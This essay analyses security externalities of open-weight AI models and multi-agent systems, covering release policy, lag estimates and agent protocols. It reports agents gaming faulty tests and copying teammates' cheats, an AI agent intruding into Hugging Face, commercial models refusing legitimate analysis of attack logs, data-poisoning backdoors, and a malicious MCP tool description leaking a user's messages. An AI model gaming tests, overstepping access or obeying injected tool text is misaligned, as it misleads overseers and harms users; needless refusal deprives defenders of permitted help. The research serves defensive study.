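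The formula assumes that all attackers are equally able to use every model, so it overstates the risk from some of them. Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a downloadable model is far from usable for anyone without such equipment. Safeguards that an expert could remove may still stop a casual user, so sᵢ also depends on the attacker.

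### Ten developers who each mean well

A dangerous model can be released even if every developer is careful. Suppose ten developers have each trained a model that would do more harm than good if released. Each assesses its model carefully but has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty developers, it is about 64%.

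The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act for all, the most optimistic member decides the outcome, and that member is more likely to be wrong in a larger group. They argued that members of such a group should give weight to the others' judgement instead of acting on their own. In the example, requiring two of the ten developers to judge a release safe would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 40% to under 9%. The rule would also hold up some beneficial releases.

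The 40% assumes that the developers err independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that any of them erred would be 5%. But if they erred, all ten would release dangerous models.

In practice, developers do not all assess models in the same way, and they do not wait for one another. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company can do minimal testing and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It also notes that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

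### Flaws that spread with the weights

A careless developer can also harm the people who build on its model in good faith. Bengio and colleagues (2026) explain that companies that build an open-weight model into their products inherit its flaws, including any weakness to attack. Some flaws may be deliberate. The 2025 update cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave when a request contained a particular trigger, regardless of the model's size. Such a fault in a popular model could end up in legal and medical software whose makers never saw the training data.

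Many open-weight models also pass through several intermediaries, often in different countries, before they reach a product. Casper and colleagues warn that any of these intermediaries can introduce a harmful behaviour, and that this makes it harder to establish who is responsible. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through ordinary further training, and standard tests often failed to detect this.

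Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can limit the spread of models modified for harmful purposes by banning them and taking down copies. By July 2025 Hugging Face alone offered more than 200,000 text-generating models, so checking them all is a large job. According to Bengio et al. (2026), removal is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined attacker can get a copy elsewhere. A model file can travel through any website or on a disk, whereas a false internet route usually has to cross a large carrier to spread far.

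Removal should work better against inherited flaws, because a company that wants a sound model has no reason to look for a banned one. But removal doesn't fix products that already contain the flawed copy.

### How long the lead lasts

The time that private weights buy depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Estimates differ with the tasks and the period:

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
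|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Various benchmarks | 5 to 22 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking ability, two models released in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI is a research group, and the 2024 figure is its own, as quoted by Özcan and colleagues. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which published its figures in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

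AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no staff or software trying to stop the attack, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company. The models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

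The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At list prices, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

A shorter lag leaves defenders less time. In the model, Commey assumes, purely for illustration, that defenders with early access turn it into working protection at a rate of 2.5 a year, or in about five months on average. At that rate, 88% of them would be ready after ten months, but only 57% after four.

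Open-weight models could fall further behind closed ones again. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match them. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (October 2026) finds no visible tendency for closed models to pull further ahead.

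### What one more release adds

Defenders of open release reply that a model should be judged only on the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible, which researchers call its marginal risk. In the invented example, a second open-weight model with Cedar's capability of 60 would not change the protection for any task.

OpenAI used this argument, among others, when it decided to release gpt-oss. Because other people could remove the model's refusals, OpenAI tested a version without relying on them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible by training it further on biology tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges. The resulting models still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI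 model that was itself below the risk level OpenAI calls High. Gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of existing open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

This was a demanding test, since few attackers could train a model as skilfully as OpenAI. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself. The margin was also small in places. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The tests also used 2025 training methods, and people will be able to apply better ones to the weights for as long as copies exist.

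More generally, small additions accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues (2026) point out. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish an open-weight model three points more capable than the last, starting from Cedar's 60. Each can truthfully say that its model exposes only a narrow band of new tasks. By the tenth release, every task up to 90 has lost its protection.

Commey argues for release on different grounds, saying that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency may steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign one. A small hospital's security team may have none of these options. In Commey's illustrative figures, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After a year without a release, 61% of skilled attackers (1 − e^(−0.95)) and 50% of defenders would have one.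 Publishing the model would therefore give it to the remaining 39% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders. But unskilled attackers, who have hardly any substitutes, would gain almost the full capability.

Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start before publishing in 31%, keeping the model private in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Keeping the model private did best in between 8% and 32% of combinations as the range widened.

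An incident in July 2026 supports Commey's point about defenders. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to a research model it was testing internally with reduced safeguards. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, the first commercial models they used refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2 on their own servers. This is a single case, and a commercial provider could have made an exception for Hugging Face. The incident also shows that keeping weights private does not protect outsiders from a lapse inside the company that holds them.

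Open weights also let users adapt a model to a minority language, or run it without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine the model directly. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies their inner workings.

Developers don't weigh all the effects on others when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. Commey observes that a company may publish weights to win users or undercut a rival's paid product, while the harm from misuse falls on strangers. A company that keeps its weights private protects its subscription income and has little reason to consider what defenders lose without access. The security externality can therefore lead a developer to be too open or not open enough.

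### Cheap models and old weaknesses

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post published in November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how attackers were using AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The attackers combined software designed for testing a company's defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster and cheaper, but it did not give the typical attacker any new capability, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

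This evidence partly supports the marginal-risk reply, since the attackers could already do what the models helped them do. But lower costs lead to more attacks, even if each one is ordinary. The attacks also seem to have needed only modest capability, so the best closed models' lead gave no protection against them. The attacks can't all be attributed to open-weight models, because the NCSC listed resold access as an alternative, and Martin's report doesn't say how often attackers used each.

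### Filters, stages and outside defences

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous things by removing material about them from its training data. In the formula, this lowers the model's capability for the dangerous task, so the model may no longer count. Bengio and colleagues (2026) report that this filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences added after training.

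Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best when developers remove a whole field of knowledge, such as the parts of biology most useful for weapons. It does little to prevent simpler behaviour, such as offensive language, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also threw out many harmless documents. Hacking is especially hard to filter because much of the same knowledge helps programmers secure software. Filtering also makes a developer's model less useful to some customers, a disadvantage that a less careful competitor avoids.

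Staged release gives selected defenders a head start before everyone else gets the weights. In Commey's model, a defender benefits only if its protection is ready before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In 2019, OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it. With Commey's values of 2.5 and 0.95, a head start of that length succeeds 66% of the time. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, and a head start that short would succeed only 7% of the time. No head start succeeds more than 72% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute first.

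Other defences are separate from the model. In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against written rules. This helps a business that wants its chatbot to follow such rules, but an attacker who runs a model privately can leave out the checker.

Defences outside the model don't depend on which model an attacker used. A company that makes DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a software company can fix a flaw. However, these companies pay for the defences, rather than the developers whose models made them more necessary.

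### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to disclose how they manage risks. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

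Many open-weight models fall well below that. Epoch AI's estimates put several of the leading ones at about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations:

| Model | Estimated training operations | Score on Epoch's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

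SB 53's training-compute threshold is 17 times the estimated compute used to train Kimi K2.5, which scores almost as well as GPT-5 did five months earlier. GPT-5's estimated training compute is also below the threshold, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. Newer and larger models, such as Kimi K3, may come closer to it.

The thresholds spare universities and small companies paperwork that most of their models don't justify. But for a task that Kimi K2.5 can do, its safeguards matter as much as those of a model from a company a hundred times richer. Several of the companies most clearly covered by the laws had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the laws make those promises harder to abandon.

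Covering more developers would not be enough because, as Zhang observes, governments have so far mostly required openness about risks rather than particular safeguards. A developer can publish a model's weights and still comply if it describes its precautions accurately. SWIFT, by contrast, requires new members to attest to their security before they can connect.

State laws would also be hard to enforce against a company with no business in the United States. Commey describes a similar gap in national rules elsewhere. China's rules on AI services cover companies that offer them to the Chinese public, but give the government no power to recall weights that people abroad have downloaded. American controls on chip exports may slow the training of a future Chinese model, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

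## 2024 to 2026: one weak AI agent in a team with a single owner

A company can also combine several AI models, open or closed, into a team of agents. Usually one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, and sub-agents each do a part and report back. The company might use an expensive model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones, often at a tenth of the price per word, to read the files.

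Agents in such a team depend on each other's reports. In the software that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built for *Aligning AI Teams*, each agent has its own conversation, can't see the others' reasoning, and exchanges information with them only through messages and shared files. An orchestrator that sends a sub-agent to read 35 documents has only what the sub-agent writes about them, much as the New York Fed had only what Bangladesh Bank's system sent it.

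If one company owns the whole team, it saves money by using a cheap sub-agent and bears the loss when the sub-agent makes a mistake. As long as the harm stays inside the company, this is a design problem and not yet a security externality. The owner has every reason to choose the best arrangement but may not know which one that is. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face also had a single owner, but it harmed outsiders.

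### How far a lapse spreads

Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, use a simple measure of spread, α, the average number of new agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. Suppose an agent that has accepted a false claim passes it to d others, and each accepts it with probability p. Then

α = d × p

With five recipients and a 10% chance of acceptance, α is 0.5. The first agent affects an average of 0.5 others, those affect 0.25, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − α), or two agents including the first. With a 30% chance, α is 1.5, and each step affects more agents than the last until few unaffected ones remain. An agent that rejects the claim acts as a check on its spread along that path.

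The idea drew attention in 2024, when Lee and Tiwari showed that harmful instructions could copy themselves from one agent to the next. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2024 experiment, Agent Smith, in which a harmful image spread between pairs of simulated agents.

Newer models resist this better. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested messages that urged agents to adopt a belief and pass it on. They judged the risk real but currently limited. In teams of six coding agents, a message calling for AI to dominate humans persuaded Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune.

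Ordinary mistakes can spread too. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave one of six copies of the model grok-4.3 a false claim and varied how many others each copy could talk to. About a third of the agents that heard the claim from the first one accepted it, however many links there were:

| Links per agent | Agents the first one affected | Share of the other five affected in the end |
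|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

With four or five links, the first agent affected more than one other agent, but the claim still stopped spreading after it reached a third of the team. Six copies of one model probably tend to accept or reject the same claims, so the claim may have convinced nearly all of them on some questions and none on others. The last column covers only 12 questions, which is too few to tell whether this happened.

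Removing links can make agents less accurate, because they also use those links to correct each other. Niu and colleagues work through a theoretical case with 32 agents, each of which is right 65% of the time alone and takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours. To be right 90% of the time, each needs 16 neighbours. Suppose an affected agent exposes each neighbour to a mistake 0.12 times on average. If neighbours accept a third of what they hear, the average number of mistakes it passes on, α, is 0.12 × 16 × 1/3 = 0.64, and mistakes die out. If they accept two-thirds, α is 1.28, and no network in this case can both reach 90% accuracy and keep mistakes from spreading.

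### A strong model that relies on a weak reader

In the spread model, a false claim can enter through one weak agent. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how much a strong orchestrator can protect against this. They wrote 180 fictional facts, stored each in a set of files, and added forged records that contradicted the genuine one. Each forgery had two deliberate flaws that a careful reader could notice: a date that did not fit and a missing catalogue line. A trial counted as a failure if a model that answered correctly without the forgery gave the false answer with it.

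They tested two unmodified commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a small reference program of their own. In one arrangement, the strong model searched the files itself. In the other, it had to rely on a sub-agent. The strong and weak models were Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra in Codex. The main results, with the type of forgery in brackets, were:

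| | Strong model reads | Weak model reads, alone | Strong model relies on weak reader | Strong model relies on equally strong reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (expert's note) | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Codex (expert's note) | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Claude Code (combination) | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Reference program (repetition) | 0/540 | Not tested | 553/900 | 11/540 |

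Strong models that read the files themselves failed in 2 of 1,080 trials. The same models failed between 11% and 61% of the time when weaker sub-agents read the files for them. Failures fell back to nearly zero when the sub-agents were equally strong, and weak sub-agents caused none when the files contained no forgery, so delegation alone was not the cause. In the reference program, the weaker the sub-agent, the more often the team failed.

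When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue line in all 180 trials, but the Haiku sub-agents' reports included this clue in only 96 of 180. The team failed in 64% of trials (54 of 84) when the report left it out. It still failed in 22% (21 of 96) when the report included it, so Opus also gave too little weight to warnings it did receive. This comparison shows only a correlation, since Haiku chose what to mention. With the expert's note, the same omission made no clear difference.

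Opus also did less checking of its own when it delegated, taking 3.2 turns using tools compared with 6.3 when it read the combined files itself. Wang and Mannby suspect that Opus can still check when it delegates but no longer has occasion to, though they did not test this directly. The forgeries did not work in a code repository, where a single search would have exposed them.

### Is a team only as safe as its weakest agent?

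Wang and Mannby conclude that the weakest-link rule holds, but their figures support a weaker claim. They ran the weak model alone in three of the cases above. With the expert's note in Claude Code, the team failed 11% of the time and the weak model 12%, which fits the rule. In Codex, the team failed 24% of the time and the weak model 32%. With the combined forgeries in Claude Code, the team failed 42% of the time and the weak model 76%, so the team's rate was only a little over halfway between the two models' own rates.

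The team and the weak reader also failed on mostly different facts. In Claude Code, Haiku alone accepted the expert's note on 22 facts. The team got only 5 of those wrong, along with 15 that Haiku had got right. The two lists would overlap much more if the orchestrator simply repeated Haiku's mistakes. Some of the difference is chance, because repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

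The strong models were not always strong, either. The 2 in 1,080 comes from four of the eleven combinations of product and forgery. Here are the other seven:

| | Strong model reads | Strong model relies on weak reader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (correction) | 17% | 71% |
| Codex (correction) | 96% | 100% |
| Codex (combination) | 55% | 68% |
| Codex (repetition) | 0% | 0% |
| Reference program (combination) | 15% | 83% |
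| Claude Code (correction without flaws) | 97% | 96% |
| Codex (correction without flaws) | 100% | 100% |

Strong models reading alone failed in 331 of 1,980 trials (17%), excluding the two flawless forgeries, which gave a reader nothing to notice. Codex's strong model already had almost no protection against the correction notice, so a weak reader could hardly make it worse. The weak reader did no harm against repetition.

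The cheap reader therefore matters most when a forgery would fool the weak model but not the strong one. The number of real forgeries like this is unknown. Because Wang and Mannby designed their forgeries so that only careful readers would detect them, their results show the effect clearly but give little evidence of how common it is.

### Giving the last agent the source

An owner does not have to replace every cheap agent that reads sources. In a simulated chain, Wang and Mannby had an attacker mislead a worker agent, which then reported to a second agent that had seen neither the attack nor the source. They tried five models as the second agent, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. With an honest worker, none of them was wrong in 780 trials. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the second agent repeated the mistake in 751 of 757 cases.

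The researchers then gave the second agent the original record as well as the worker's report. The workers were fooled as often as before, but the second agent made no mistakes in 780 trials, so the models could judge the evidence once they had it. A check on the path needs its own access to the facts, or it will repeat the error it was meant to catch.

The same approach worked in smaller tests on the real products. With no defence, the team failed in 15 of 40 trials. It failed in 3 when a checking agent made the sub-agent quote the original record, in 1 when the checker knew only that the files might be unreliable, and in none when the orchestrator was told to read the record itself. With 40 trials each, the differences between the defences are too small to rank them.

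Rereading the source need not cost much. If a strong model costs 10 cents per file and a cheap one costs 1 cent, having the strong model read all 35 files costs $3.50. Having the cheap model read them all and the strong one reread the four files that the answer depends on costs 75 cents. The saving disappears if the strong model has to search for evidence that the cheap one omitted.

### When agents copy a cheat

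A sub-agent's mistake can also spread to other agents doing the same kind of work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and invited agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the answer the test expected. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6-luna.

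Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members given an empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

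Later, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record also cheated. Only 4% did so if the record contained nothing but honest work. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may depend on the setting, since Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

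When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%. A rejected cheat may still show other agents a method that gets past the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 (34%) still cheated. About the same share cheated in the first round, when the record was empty, so the rejected cheats may have added little to what the instructions had already encouraged.

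Warnings worked if they came early enough. One honest agent's warning in the team chat cut cheating to 20% when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, but 82% cheated despite the same warning when the record showed that it had. In teams of seven where the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

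Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the other 191, the share who cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12% instead. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

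Not all of this came from the planted cheater, since only six of the about 21 agents that make up the 11% could have seen its code. A separate experiment showed that seeing honest teammates fail also pushed some agents to cheat. None of the agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Vaid suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests. An owner can easily require this because the owner writes the acceptance rules. The requirement would remove the signal that did most to spread the cheating.

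### One stubborn agent

Agents that discuss a question can also lead each other to a wrong answer. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, put one agent that always defended a wrong answer into groups of four to eight. The groups discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The attack's success rate was the share of the other agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that the group got right without an attacker.

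To predict the outcome, Abedini and colleagues borrowed a model of how people's opinions change in groups. After each round, an agent's opinion is a mixture:

new opinion = g × first opinion + (1 − g) × [k × current opinion + (1 − k) × neighbours' average]

Here g is the agent's attachment to its first opinion, k is its reluctance to change its current one, and the average gives more weight to neighbours it trusts more. If g is zero for everyone else, a single attacker that never changes its opinion eventually converts the whole group. If g is above zero, the others settle somewhere between their own first opinions and the attacker's.

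How far the honest agents move depends on the attacker's position in the network. Suppose there are six agents, and the five honest ones end up giving equal weight to their own first opinion and to what they hear. If the attacker is at the centre of a star, where all messages pass through it, the other five hear only the attacker and each moves halfway towards it. Counting the attacker itself, its opinion then makes up (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or 58%, of the group's average. Under the same assumptions, the share is 31% if every agent talks to every other, and 23% if the attacker is at the edge of the star.

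In the experiments, the attack succeeded 65% of the time from the centre, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% from the edge, averaged over six models. The model's percentages are shares of the average opinion rather than success rates, but their order is the same. An orchestrator usually sits at the centre of the star.

The owner can tell agents whom to trust. In one defence, every agent first answered ten questions to which the owner knew the answers. Each then received a trust score, the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right scored 0.64. The owner attached the scores to messages and told agents to rely on them more than on anything else. This worked well until the attacker learned to answer the test questions correctly and start lying afterwards:

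| Model | No scores | Scores from the test | Same scores, attacker passes the test | Scores also updated later, attacker passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

A fixed score that the attacker had earned honestly was far worse than no score, because it led the other agents to trust the attacker. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions repaired most of the damage, but against the simpler attacker, three of the five models still did worse than with no scores. The defence also needs a steady supply of questions whose answers the owner already knows, and an owner who has one may have less need of the agents.

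### Nobody's job

Srinivasan and colleagues found that a team can be less safe than one agent even when none of its members is weak or hostile. They gave the same tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine agents, all running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost about $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

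Teams gave up safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and between 12 and 17 points with the others. An owner could not have predicted either result from how a single agent behaved.

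Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Team members did all three less often. Some noticed the harm but decided it was outside their part of the work.

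They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the plain team remained after they accounted for these three behaviours. If the advantage came from them, it should mostly disappear:

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, compared with the plain team | Same, after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
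| Team with a named safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. This role seems to have worked by ensuring that someone tested and repaired the program. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made every coder more cautious. The two together were the most reliable remedy in both tasks, though with Opus 4.6 the team's news recommender still scored 8 points below the single agent's.

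Reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. This fits Cheng's theoretical argument that extra checkers can relax because they expect the others to do the work.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. A third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, gave a similar result with Opus 4.1. Its teams wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent once they had an independent ethics lead. All the models were Claude models, and the tests used a single agent's choice as the standard of safe behaviour, although a single agent can also choose badly.

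A safety lead also gives one agent the power to change everyone else's work. Every agent in these teams was cooperative, so the experiments do not show what a misled lead would do. Abedini and colleagues' results suggest caution, since a stubborn agent did by far the most harm when it was at the centre of the group. The lead is therefore a poor place to save money with a cheap model, and it should read the original evidence rather than the coders' reports.

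## 2025 to 2026: AI agents of different owners on shared protocols

A company that owns every agent in a team bears the losses from the weakest one's mistakes and can change the team's rules. Neither is true when the agents have different owners. A small firm's agent may order goods through another company's agent, using tools that a third party wrote, and nobody has authority over all of them.

### What the protocols check

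Agents of different owners need a common way to exchange requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools such as a calendar, a database or a payment service. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the agent's software sends it requests. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

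The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent that takes requests publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do and how callers must log in. More than 150 organisations support A2A, including Microsoft, IBM and SAP, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

Owners find tools in public registries, such as PyPI for Python software, an open catalogue of MCP servers, and collections of "skills" (packaged instructions and code for a particular task).

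Both protocols can check who is calling. In MCP, the user logs in through a browser and approves a list of permissions, such as reading files. The agent's software then receives a token, a digital pass that works only at that server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this process optional. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed MCP in May 2026 and found that many implementations had no login. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) also warns that a server can often gain new abilities after a user has approved it, without asking again.

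A2A requires an agent to check that a caller is allowed to perform each operation. An agent can also sign its card so that others can confirm which web domain the card came from. An agent that needs more authority during a task can pause and ask for it, and the request can pass back through a chain of agents to a person. But *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that promotes its own identity service, points out that A2A doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The protocols can therefore provide evidence that an owner approved something, but often not that the approval covered a particular action.

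Neither protocol can detect whether somebody has misled an agent. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's description of its tool led the agent's software to give away the user's messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use. Labels on MCP tools can state, for example, that a tool only reads data, but Model Context Protocol (2026) tells developers not to trust the labels unless they trust the server.

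### One order, three owners

Suppose a furniture workshop buys oak from a sawmill through a broker, and each of the three businesses has its own agent.

1. The workshop's agent checks the signature on the broker's Agent Card and asks the broker's agent for $20,000 of oak. The broker's agent confirms that the caller is the workshop's agent.
2. The broker's agent agrees a price with the sawmill's agent. It also reads the broker's email, where a thief has sent a forged message with a "new" bank account for the sawmill. The broker uses a cheap model, which believes the message.
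3. The broker's agent sends the workshop's agent the price, the delivery date and the thief's account number.
4. The workshop's owner approves $20,000 for the oak. Her agent makes a bank transfer through a payment tool, which confirms that the agent's token is genuine and allows payments.

Every login was genuine, as in the Bangladesh Bank theft, when thieves used the bank's own connection to SWIFT. The workshop has lost $20,000 and still owes the sawmill for the oak. The broker has lost nothing directly, though it may have to give a partial refund or may lose a customer.

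Suppose the broker has 500 customers and receives ten such forgeries a year, each on a $20,000 order. The cheap model accepts 20% of them as genuine. A stronger model would accept 1% and cost the broker $6,000 more a year. The broker bears a tenth of each loss through refunds and lost customers.

| Expected cost per year | Cheap model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the model, paid by the broker | $0 | $6,000 |
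| Thefts, broker's share | $4,000 | $200 |
| Thefts, customers' share | $36,000 | $1,800 |
| Broker's total | $4,000 | $6,200 |
| Everyone's total | $40,000 | $8,000 |

The broker saves $2,200 a year by keeping the cheap model, which costs its customers an extra $34,200. It has a reason to improve only if

s × $38,000 > $6,000

where s is the share of the losses that the broker bears and $38,000 is the amount of theft that the stronger model prevents. The broker would have to bear about 16% of the losses, and it bears 10%.

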